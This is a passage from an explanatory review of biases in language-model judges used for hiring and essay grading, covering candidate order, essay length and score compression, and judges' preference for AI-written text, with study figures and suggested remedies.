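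So when a question forces the model to choose between equally matched candidates, order often only breaks the tie. When applicants clearly differ, whether order affects the choice seems to depend on which model is judging. The hiring results loosely fit the pattern that Norman and colleagues found with chatbot answers, where small, cheap judges were the most biased. But the hiring studies also differed in their prompts and résumés, so the choice of model may not fully explain the results.

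### Longer lists

Recruiters often want a whole batch of candidates ranked. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (April 2026), Du and Liu used records from a recruitment platform. They mixed one résumé that a recruiter had approved for a job with 14 random others, and moved the approved résumé through all 15 positions in the list.

The small model ChatGLM3-6B did well when the approved résumé came first, but its accuracy fell sharply as the résumé moved down the list and recovered slightly at the end. GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model, was better overall but also did worse when the approved résumé was in the middle. This resembles a known weakness of language models, which tend to overlook documents in the middle of a long prompt.

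Part of the first résumé's advantage came from its label, which was always "A". When Du and Liu shuffled the letters, a version of the small model that they had trained on recruitment data no longer favoured first place and did slightly worse there. Rozado found the same preference for "Candidate A". An employer who shuffles the résumés should therefore shuffle their labels separately.

Du and Liu also redesigned how their model processes a list of résumés, which reduced the spread in performance between positions in the list about fifteenfold. The redesign requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial chatbot can't copy it.

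### Comparison with human interviewers

The order of candidates also affects human interviewers. Yin and colleagues cite studies of employment interviews going back to 1958, along with research on the advantages of coming first or last. Psychologists have also studied contrast effects, in which an average applicant looks better after a weak one and worse after a strong one. By 1973 they were testing ways to train interviewers to avoid these effects.

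The models favored the first candidate when quality was high and later ones as it fell, and they preferred the middle of three. Yin and colleagues know of no similar patterns in people. But they did not give recruiters the same résumés, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people or models are more easily swayed by order. It is also harder to find out whether order sways interviewers only when candidates seem equally good. A researcher can give a model the same choice 600 times in fresh sessions, but a person would remember it.

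Models have one clear advantage over interviewers, who can't forget an outstanding candidate they have just seen. If an employer sends each application in a separate request, the previous applicant can't affect the score. The employer loses this advantage by pasting one application after another into the same conversation.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to randomise the order. Yin and colleagues object that this merely randomises who benefits from the bias. In their example, at temperature 0, a random order gives the job to the weaker candidate half the time. Randomising is still fairer to applicants if the software would otherwise list them by surname or date of application, because the same people may then benefit repeatedly. But it doesn't make the employer's choices more accurate.

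Showing each pair in both orders can leave many pairs undecided. In *WARP* (2026), several models judged AI-generated text this way, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. Ties made up 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons and as many as 71% of DeepSeek v3.2's. An employer would have to settle such cases some other way, and choosing whoever is higher on the list would bring the bias back.

Yin and colleagues instead recommend asking many times at a high temperature, in both orders. Rozado similarly advises averaging repeated verdicts over random orders. This estimates the probabilities that some models report directly. It works in the example, where *b* wins with 62.5% of the choices, but it takes many requests. Chance can easily move an even split by 20 percentage points in 20 comparisons, but rarely by more than four in 600.

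The number of runs needed to try every order rises quickly with the number of candidates. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked one model 600 times to choose one of three candidates, 100 times in each of the six possible orders. Fifteen candidates have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so an employer could try only a tiny sample of them.

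Repeated sampling also fails when the bias is very strong. Suppose the bonus in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.2. Random variation of at most 0.4 could never overcome it, so whichever candidate was shown first would win every time, and the totals would be 50–50 even though *b* is better. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini always chose the first of the best résumés, and 600 further comparisons produced an even split. Nobody can tell from such a split whether the model is indifferent or has a preference that the bias hides completely.

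Du and Liu tried to exploit the bias by having another program sort the most likely matches to the top before the model saw the list. The share of lists in which ChatGLM3-6B ranked the approved résumé first rose from 8% to 23%, but for GLM-4-Plus it rose only from 68% to 70%. If the sorting program ranks an applicant too low, though, the model's position bias makes the mistake worse.

Scoring résumés one at a time avoids order effects, but whether it improves accuracy depends on the model. GLM-4-Plus, the stronger model, ranked the approved résumé first in 68% of cases when given the whole list and in 62% when it scored each résumé separately. For the weaker ChatGLM3-6B, the figure was 8% with the whole list and 33% with separate scoring.

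The scale a model uses can also affect whether it penalizes missing qualifications. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé. When the models scored résumés out of 100, every model's scores fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. When they could only shortlist or reject, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weakened résumé less often in only two jobs. But employers can't carry a pass mark over from one model to another, because the score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

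Scoring candidates one at a time may not remove every effect of order, because the order of any grades or examples listed in the prompt may also affect the score. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested models that sort texts into ordered grades and found that no correction it tried eliminated position bias. Applicants may also receive equal scores, and if the software then lists them by date of application, that date determines who appears first.

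For most employers, the best approach is probably to score each application separately on a fine scale, compare only the applicants near the cut-off, showing each pair in both orders, and have a person decide when the two verdicts disagree. None of these studies tested that combination, but it would limit the extra requests to close decisions, where order matters most.

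## Length: a bias that can reverse when people's essays are graded

Judge models often prefer longer machine-written text, as in the news-summary study by Zarei and colleagues. With school essays, they tend to make the opposite error, giving long essays lower marks than human graders would. They still give longer essays higher marks on average, but they often reward length much less than human graders do.

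The clearest evidence comes from *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), which used 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had given each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6. Rangel and Davalos gave 18 open-weight models the official rubric and one essay at a time, and asked for a whole-number mark and a one-sentence reason. Four proprietary models marked only the first 50 essays, so the results on length come from the open-weight models.

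Human marks correlated with essay length at 0.73. For the models, the median correlation was 0.42, and none exceeded 0.51. In the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words), the median model gave 0.52 points more than the human raters. In the longest fifth (478 words or more), it gave 0.78 points less. All 18 models showed this trend.

The largest errors followed the same pattern. On 36 essays, at least two thirds of the models differed from the human mark by two points or more. The 24 essays they marked too low had a median length of 674 words, about twice the usual length. The 12 they marked too high had a median of 236 words.

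### Score compression

The models also rarely used the ends of the scale, a pattern called score compression. Marks of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' marks, compared with 85% of human marks. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans gave a 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans gave a 1.

The best writers lose the most marks. The median model gave matching marks to only 3% of the 72 essays that humans had scored 5 or 6, so outstanding essays usually looked only competent. The weakest writers gain marks, but a teacher who relies on those marks may not notice that they need help. These errors may not show up in a model's average mark. Kimi-K2.6 compressed the scale like the others, but its marks averaged only 0.01 points below the human ones.

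Compression, the tendency to pull marks towards the middle of the scale, explains part of the length pattern. The average human mark rose from 1.88 in the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 in the longest fifth. A model that compresses its marks will therefore over-score short essays and under-score long ones, even if length itself doesn't affect its marking.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers usually measure agreement between automated and human marks with quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It compares the actual gaps between the two sets of marks with the gaps that chance would produce:

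```
QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the marks for the same essay)
          / (average squared gap if essays and marks were matched at random)
```

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Because the formula squares the gaps, an error of two points costs four times as much as an error of one. Here is an invented example with four essays:

| Human mark | Model mark | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
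| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |

The average squared gap is 7/4, or 1.75. Pairing every human mark with every model mark gives an average squared gap of 5, so QWK is 1 − 1.75/5 = 0.65. The model ranked no essay above a better one, though it gave the best two the same mark. Compression alone keeps QWK below 0.70, the usual minimum for using an automated scoring system.

The open-weight models reached between 0.27 and 0.60, while two human raters reach 0.745 on these essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, about the same as the human raters, but that estimate is based on only 50 essays, and the true figure could plausibly be from 0.59 to 0.85. The strongest models may therefore have less of a problem than the open-weight ones.

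### Why a word count beat the models

A model that ranks essays well but uses the scale differently from human raters can be calibrated. Rangel and Davalos used 100 essays with human marks to find five cut-points that divided a model's output into six bands, one for each mark. They then applied the cut-points to the other 900 essays, and repeated this with 40 random splits.

They did the same with word counts in place of a model's marks. Word count alone reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any uncalibrated open-weight model and higher than the calibrated average of the best three (0.621). This doesn't make word count a good way to judge writing, because human marks follow length closely and QWK is high for anything that reproduces human marks, including the raters' mistakes. Word counts also take many different values, so cut-points can divide the essays more finely than they can with a single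 model that gives nearly every essay a 2, 3 or 4.

Combining the three models with word count worked best, with a QWK of 0.758. In one of the splits, the formula was:

```
score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average mark from three models)
              + 1.39 × (natural logarithm of the number of words)
```

Doubling an essay's length adds nearly a full point to its score if the models' marks stay the same. One 610-word essay, which all three models gave a 3 and the human raters gave a 5, gets a score of about 3.7, in the band for a 4. At half the length, it would get about 2.7, in the band for a 3.

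The table shows how far calibration on 100 essays repaired the compression.

| Method | Essays with a human 5 or 6 that also got a 5 or 6 | Essays with a human 1 that also got a 1 | Errors of two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Three models, calibrated | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Word count, calibrated | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three models and word count, calibrated | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

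Calibrating the models' marks without word count restored the high and low marks but produced more large errors. Adding word count fixed that, but it rewarded length directly. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to decide marks that matter because it can reward verbosity. When they calibrated on six essay topics and tested on the seventh, the combined method averaged 0.74, but on essays about car-free cities, the longest in the sample, word count made the results worse than no calibration.

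Roy and colleagues recommend a similar step for hiring, a small pilot study for each job. But if the employer calibrates the system on recruiters' past decisions, it will also learn to overvalue whatever those recruiters did, just as the essay formula learned to count words.

### Other collections of essays

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how marks correlate with essay length in three collections of essays. One of them, ASAP 2.0, has a single overall mark per essay. The other two contain essays by learners of English, with separate marks for criteria such as organisation and grammar. The table gives the correlations for human raters and for Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose marks agreed best with theirs.

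| Collection | Human raters | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The correlation between essay length and score changed fairly little between collections for the model, but a great deal for the human raters. This is mostly why the model seems to undervalue length on ASAP 2.0 and overvalue it on ELLIPSE. So judge models don't always show the reversal, even when they grade essays.

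Llama also graded grammar much more harshly than humans did. When the prompt listed only the names of the criteria, its grammar marks on ELLIPSE's 1-to-5 scale were on average 1.04 points lower than the human raters' marks. For cohesion, the difference was only 0.12. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive mistakes as long as the meaning is clear. Their prompt also didn't mention that the writers were learning English, so the model may have held them to the standard of a native speaker.

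This harshness was so consistent that five essays were usually enough to detect it. A school could correct for it by adding a constant to each grammar mark. But that wouldn't undo the score compression that Kucia and colleagues also found for nearly every criterion.

The way a prompt divides the task can also change the length pattern. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, tested four models small enough to run on a cheap graphics card, using an older set of school essays. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and method, the models' marks fell relative to human marks as essays got longer. When the models marked each criterion separately and the researchers rescaled the results, this trend largely disappeared for the models that used the scale sensibly. Word count still predicted human marks better than any of the models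 did.

### What a weak correlation can't show

Kucia and colleagues infer from the ASAP 2.0 result that the model follows the rubric more strictly and avoids the human habit of confusing length with quality. The correlation doesn't show this, though it may be true.

Marks that contain more random error correlate less with everything, including length. If a model's mark were just a noisy copy of the human mark, its correlation with length would be its correlation with human marks multiplied by the correlation between human marks and length. In the data from Rangel and Davalos, the median correlation between model and human marks was 0.53, and the correlation between human marks and length was 0.73, so the product is about 0.39. The observed median correlation between model marks and length was 0.42. This check is rough because it combines medians across models, but it suggests that the models'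 marks may correlate less with length simply because they agree less with human marks in general.

A model could also give extra marks for padding and still show a weaker correlation between length and score than human graders do, if it gave less credit for the well-developed arguments that long essays tend to contain. Testing this requires changing the length without changing the content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with general answers rather than essays, adding filler to some and cutting others short. At least three of the five judges preferred the padded version to the original, while Claude slightly preferred the original. All five could usually tell that a shortened answer was worse, so a judge can recognise missing content and still reward filler.

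In the closest experiment with people's writing, Walsh and Ivan padded 545 answers to their situational-judgement test, which measures skills such as collaboration. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 |
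| Repeat the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |

Restating the situation made the answers 77% longer but had practically no effect on the score, and repeating the answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025), which found that repeating an essay's text raised scores in another automated system by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

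The design of Walsh and Ivan's system may explain why it resisted padding. A language model identifies specific features, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a statistical formula trained on human ratings turns them into a score, so repeating a point adds no new feature. A model that gives an overall mark directly doesn't have this protection, so the result may not apply to the essay graders that Rangel and Davalos tested.

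Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, a study of short answers that economics students in Germany wrote in class. GPT-4 and three human examiners marked the answers against a sample solution. When GPT-4 marked answers one at a time, it gave the shorter ones 0.13 points more than the examiners did and the longer ones 0.29 points more. GPT-4's general leniency explains some of this, but longer answers still got extra points after the researchers controlled for the examiners' marks.

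Telling GPT-4 to ignore length made almost no difference. The bias halved when GPT-4 had to check the answer against each point in the sample solution before adding up the marks. The researchers found no length bias when GPT-4 ranked five answers instead of awarding points.

### Do human graders overvalue length?

If human graders give too much credit for length, a model that gives it less credit may be fairer. But longer essays often have more examples, better-developed arguments and more answers to objections, which graders should reward.

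In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) examined 2,389 English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write, and trained raters marked the essays. The researchers estimated each student's English ability from reading and listening tests, school grades and the student's confidence in writing English. These estimates, together with background factors such as gender and country, explained 38% of the variation in marks. Essay length explained another 24%.

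That looks like a bias towards length, but none of those measures captures how well a student develops an argument, so some of the extra 24% could be a fair reward for better-developed arguments.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays of different lengths that trained raters had given the same score. The trainees gave the shorter ones higher marks. Among the weakest essays, the short ones averaged 2.33 and the long ones 1.49. If the trained raters were right, the trainees were biased against length. But if the trained raters had given extra marks for length, the long essays were worse than short essays with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark them down.

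The language models' marks are ambiguous in the same way, because the models also marked long essays lower than trained raters did. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that inexperienced teachers are less biased than trained experts, and they regard some reward for length as reasonable. Length can be a sign of fluency in a timed essay, but in an email it may just be a sign of rambling. A school that wants to know whether its model undervalues long essays must therefore first decide what the assignment is meant to test. It could then ask raters to judge the argument separately from the overall mark, which would help show what the extra words contributed.

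### Possible reasons for the reversal

Grading a school essay differs from judging a chatbot answer in several ways that might explain the reversal. When grading an essay, the judge usually has a rubric, it sees one text at a time, and a person wrote the text.

A rubric may help, but probably less with essays than with factual questions. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), models graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, but after comparing the writers, Lin concluded that the judges gave no extra credit for length. Removing the detailed criteria from the rubric made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well made the judges agree less and give higher scores. An argumentative essay has no official answer, and the ASAP 2.0 rubric only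 describes what each level looks like. Lin's answers were also written by language models, so judges can apparently ignore length even when the author isn't human.

Scoring texts one at a time doesn't remove the preference for length either. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, people and models scored AI-generated answers to health questions. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20 for human evaluators and for GPT-5, but by 1.98 for GPT-OSS, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. In Rangel and Davalos's study, however, two GPT-OSS models rewarded length less than human raters did. In Al Zubaer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had a sample solution and scored human-written answers separately, but it still gave longer answers too many points, though that model dates from 2023.

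A difference in how much people rewarded length explains these results better. They rewarded it only slightly in the health answers but strongly in the ASAP 2.0 essays, so a model with a moderate preference for length would look biased towards it in the first case and against it in the second. The three collections in Kucia and colleagues' study also fit this explanation. The prompt matters too, since Al Zubaer and colleagues halved GPT-4's length bias on the same answers by changing only the instructions.

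### CVs and interview answers

There is much less evidence about length in hiring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) checked whether longer résumés did better in a study of anonymised applications. In side-by-side comparisons, the average correlation between length and winning was −0.02. In single scoring, longer résumés got slightly lower scores, with an average correlation of −0.11. But the résumés differed only slightly in length, mainly in a section on languages and hobbies, so these results are weak evidence of how a one-page résumé would fare against a four-page one.

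It is hard to test the effect of length separately from that of content. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a program to lengthen and shorten résumés, but dropped the test because the longer versions also contained more substance. In a sample of 40 pairs, 18 of the lines that differed contained specific figures or achievements, which an employer could reasonably reward. Chen and Xiao's redundantly worded résumés avoid this problem, but their count of changed verdicts doesn't show whether the extra words helped or hurt.

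For interviews, the closest test used computer-generated conversations. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compare whole interviews and told them to ignore length. The models slightly preferred shorter interviews, but they also preferred those with longer individual turns. The paper's claim that the instruction countered length bias is unsupported because there was no comparison without the instruction. The models were also judging the quality of the dialogues, not choosing whom to hire.

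Manakul and colleagues found that audio models favor longer spoken answers, and the same bias could appear when models assess recorded interviews. An interview rubric may have the opposite effect. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) uses criteria chosen in consultation with HR managers, and these include conciseness, so a model that follows them should give a rambling answer a lower mark.

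## A model's own writing against human writing

Many applicants now have a language model write part of their application, and judge models tend to favour the result over what people write themselves. Most of this seems to be a preference for AI-written text in general, rather than the self-preference seen when models judge chatbot answers. If so, almost any AI tool will help applicants, whichever model the employer uses, and people who write for themselves will be at a disadvantage.

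### Two summaries of the same person

The most direct test comes from Xu and colleagues, who used 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupational fields had written them before language models came into wide use. Each of nine models wrote a new summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the résumé, and then judged its own summaries against the human ones.

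The prompt included only the two summaries, in random order, without the rest of the résumé or a job description. It presented them as two candidates, and the judge had to pick the stronger one by answering "A" or "B", with no option for a tie.

Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones. After the regression controls described earlier, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points for six of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It was 28 points for Mistral 7B, 12 for LLaMA 3.2 3B and about zero for LLaMA 3.2 1B.

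These figures are differences between two selection rates that add up to 100%. A gap of 82 points means that the judge chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. A gap of 67 points means about 83% against 17%. A press release from Xu's university, Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), calls them "self-preference rates" of 67% to 82%, so a reader could easily conclude that some models chose their own text in only two thirds of cases. The abstract of the 2025 conference version by Xu and colleagues also uses the term "rates", for figures that then ranged from 68% to 92%.

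### Better writing or more information?

The models' summaries often contained more information than the human ones. In one example from the paper's appendix, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude, a wish to work in customer service and a talent for solving network issues. GPT-4o's summary of the same person lists a bachelor's degree, fluency in Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The judge couldn't see the rest of the résumé, where those facts also appeared. A recruiter shown only the two summaries might also have picked GPT-4o's.

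The summaries also differed in length. The researchers limited the models to 80 words, but the human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 84 or more. The regression adjusts for length, but it includes no measure of whether a summary mentions a degree.

Xu and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another version of the experiment, where they gave each model the applicant's own summary and told it to improve the wording without adding or removing facts. For the same six models, the gap after controls was 47 to 69 points, so the models chose their own polished version 73% to 84% of the time. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 points to 49, while GPT-4-turbo's hardly changed. Extra information therefore seems to explain a good part of the preference in some models and little of it in others.

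The polished summaries may simply have been better written. To check this, Xu and colleagues used their 18 human raters, but only three of them worked on each pairing of sources, which gave 90 judgements. They report that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even in pairs where the raters preferred the human one, but they don't give a figure for this.

That is some evidence that the models weren't just rewarding quality, but the raters had a different task. The raters could open the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the models chose the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé. A summary that leaves out a degree might suit a rater who prefers brevity and still make the candidate look weaker to a model that sees only the summary.

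### Simulated shortlists

To estimate how this could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in the 24 fields. In each run they took five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the judge's. The judge then picked four of the ten entries. If it had no preference, it would have picked two of each kind on average.

Candidates with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the field. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work.

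These percentages may be relative, or they may be differences in percentage points, which is what "more likely" means elsewhere in the paper. With four places for ten summaries, the chances of an AI-written summary and a human-written one being chosen add up to 80%. If the 60% is relative, the chances are about 49% and 31%, and AI-written summaries take about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a difference of 60 points, the chances are 70% and 10%, and AI-written summaries take 3.5 places.

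Xu and colleagues describe this as an advantage for candidates who use the same model as the employer. The simulation can't show that, because it contained no summaries by other models. An applicant who used a different AI tool might have done just as well.

### Its own writing or any AI writing?

The same researchers did compare models' summaries with each other, outside the simulation. The table shows by how many percentage points each judge preferred its own summaries to a rival's. A negative number means the judge preferred the rival's. The last column converts the paper's regression coefficients with the formula given earlier.

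| Judge | Rival writer | Gap before controls | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 70B | 45 | 5 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 2 | −3 (not significant) |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 (not significant) |

Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred its own summaries to those of other models, and this preference was much weaker than its preference for its own summaries over human ones. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When the models only polished summaries that applicants had written, GPT-4o preferred both other models' versions to its own. With human ratings as the measure of quality, none of the three judges showed a significant preference for its own text over another model's.

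A study outside hiring found a similar result. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two products, two research papers or two films. Both options were really the same item, described once by a human and once by a model. The models saw every pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also made such choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written description.

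| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People sometimes preferred the AI-written text too, as the human column shows, so Laurito and colleagues count only the excess over the human figure as bias. By that standard the bias is very large for product advertisements, moderate for GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. They call their human sample preliminary, and six people per category is too few to settle how much of the models' preference could be due to the quality of the text.

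The five judges had also written the descriptions, so the data can show whether each judge liked its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, worked this out from the published results. With five writers and five judges there are 25 combinations for each kind of item, and in five of them the judge is assessing its own text. The own-model premium is the average share of wins in those five combinations minus the average in the other 20:

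```
products:   78.8% − 77.5% = 1.3 points
abstracts:  60.5% − 61.5% = −1.0 points
films:      67.4% − 62.0% = 5.4 points
```

This subtraction is fair because every writer and every judge appears equally often, so a writer that all the judges rate highly, or a judge that rates all AI text highly, can't create a premium.

Across all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested this result by reassigning which judge counted as the writer's own model in all 120 possible ways. The premium was at least as large in 14% of them, so chance could easily have produced it. A premium of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of two or three points remains possible.

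The preference for AI-written text in general was far larger. Each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether models share one taste, but the calculation uses public data that anyone can check.

Position bias can make a judge look biased against its own text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than the other judges chose them. But on 72% of those pairs it picked the same slot in both orders, so each side got one win. When order didn't decide the outcome, it chose its own text 83% of the time, two points more often than the other judges did.

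Żatuchin found one experiment, by Tan and colleagues (2024), with a much larger own-model premium of about 15 points. Models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved by search and one written by a language model. A passage that a model wrote itself repeats information the model already had, so the model may have favored it for its content. This is much less likely with a summary of a stranger's career, because the model has little prior information that the summary could match.

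When language models judge people's work, the main bias that carries over is a preference for AI-written text. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Recent tests on chatbot answers also show little sign that models generally prefer their own text. According to Żatuchin's review, Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges in 2026 on answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine favoured the other model's.

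### Application essays in Ghana

Real applicants choose whether to use AI, and they differ in what they have to say. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied 697 eligible applicants to a non-profit organisation in Ghana that was hiring graduates in 2023 to teach in rural schools. Each applicant answered six essay questions. Human evaluators and GPT-4 graded every answer separately from 1 to 5, using the organisation's rubric.

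Awuah and colleagues used detection software to find the AI-written answers. At the strict threshold they chose, it flagged none of the essays from the previous year, before ChatGPT existed. In 2023 it flagged 45% of the answers, and 60% of applicants had at least one flagged answer.

GPT-4 graded AI-written answers 13% higher than answers applicants had written themselves, while human graders graded them 10% higher. GPT-4 also gave higher grades than the human graders did, by about 0.67 points on applicants' own answers and about 0.84 points on AI-written ones. At first, the human graders gave AI-written answers about as much extra credit as GPT-4 did. They became more sceptical as they read more applications and roughly halved that credit, although the rubric didn't ask them to consider who had written the answer.

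The 13% can't be attributed to bias alone, because applicants who used AI differed from the others. For instance, they were less likely to have applied before or to have come through a personal referral. The AI-written answers were also about 40 words longer and less likely to contain specific details such as the applicant's university. Awuah and colleagues suggest that these answers may actually have met the rubric better, though that wouldn't make the applicants better teachers. Many applicants probably used ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, so the result also can't distinguish self-preference from a preference for AI text in general.

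The effect in Ghana is much smaller than the one in the résumé experiment, and the design of the two studies could explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues paired two summaries of the same person, so only the wording, and any facts that one summary left out, could decide the outcome. A judge with a slight but consistent preference for AI prose would then choose it nearly every time. The 82-point gap therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but it is little evidence of whether that preference could outweigh real differences between candidates. In Ghana, by contrast, GPT-4 scored each answer separately against a rubric, and the answers came from different people.

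GPT-4 still chose applicants well despite giving extra credit to AI-written answers. The organisation randomly assigned applications to be decided by human grades, by GPT-4's grades or by humans who had seen GPT-4's grade. It then invited everyone above a cut-off to a day of interviews, group work and mock teaching, run by people who hadn't graded the essays and didn't know which method had selected each applicant. About 38% of the applicants GPT-4 assessed received an offer, compared with 21% of those assessed by humans who hadn't seen its grade.

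Part of that difference arose because GPT-4 graded generously, so more people reached the interviews. But among the ten best-graded applicants under each method, plus those tied with them, the shares were about 71% and 33%. This compares two whole grading methods, so it can't show whether the extra credit GPT-4 gave AI-written answers made its choices better or worse.

Schools face the same issue, because pupils can submit essays written by a model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bevilacqua and colleagues in which language-model graders tended to rate GPT-written essays above human ones. A pupil who writes without help could then get a lower mark than one who learned less and used a chatbot. To tell how much of the difference is bias, a researcher would also need human marks for the same essays. In Ghana, where such marks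 were available, people gave the AI-written answers nearly as much extra credit as the model graders did.

### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for these preferences. The first is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tested three models on summaries and found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text. Xu and colleagues think this may also explain why the larger models in their experiment had the stronger bias, since other research suggests that larger models recognise their own text better.

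Self-recognition doesn't explain the résumé results well, though. If the judges favoured text because they recognised it as their own, they should have preferred it to other models' text, and mostly they didn't. Two studies that Żatuchin cites, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. The effect of model size also has a simpler explanation. Larger models probably write better summaries, and they judge more consistently, so any preference they have shows up more clearly.

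The second explanation is familiarity. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word. Perplexity measures how badly a text fits those predictions:

```
perplexity = exp(− average of ln P(next word | words so far))
```

If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/5, the text's perplexity is 5, and if the probability is 1/50, it is 50. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking words to which it gave high probability.

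Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity (more predictable) text, whoever had written it. Self-preference would then be one case of a wider preference for predictable text. This could also explain why judges agree with one another. Different companies train their models on much the same material, so text that is predictable to one model is probably fairly predictable to the others. According to Żatuchin's review, *Beyond the Surface* found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, which also suggests that style accounts for much of it.

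Familiarity is the more plausible explanation for the résumé results, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so this remains a guess. Even if familiarity is the cause, the judges may not be wrong, because clear, conventional prose is easier to predict than muddled prose, and a judge that rewards clarity will tend to reward low perplexity too. A researcher could test the familiarity explanation by having the judges compare human summaries with low perplexity to AI-written ones with high perplexity. If the explanation is right, the judges should favour the human ones.

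### Telling the judge to ignore the source

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumés. The second was a majority vote on each pair between the original judge and two small models with little or no self-preference, LLaMA 3.2 1B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points. The last column gives the gap calculated for a vote in which two coin tosses replace the small models.

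| Judge | Original gap | With the instruction | With two small models | With two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

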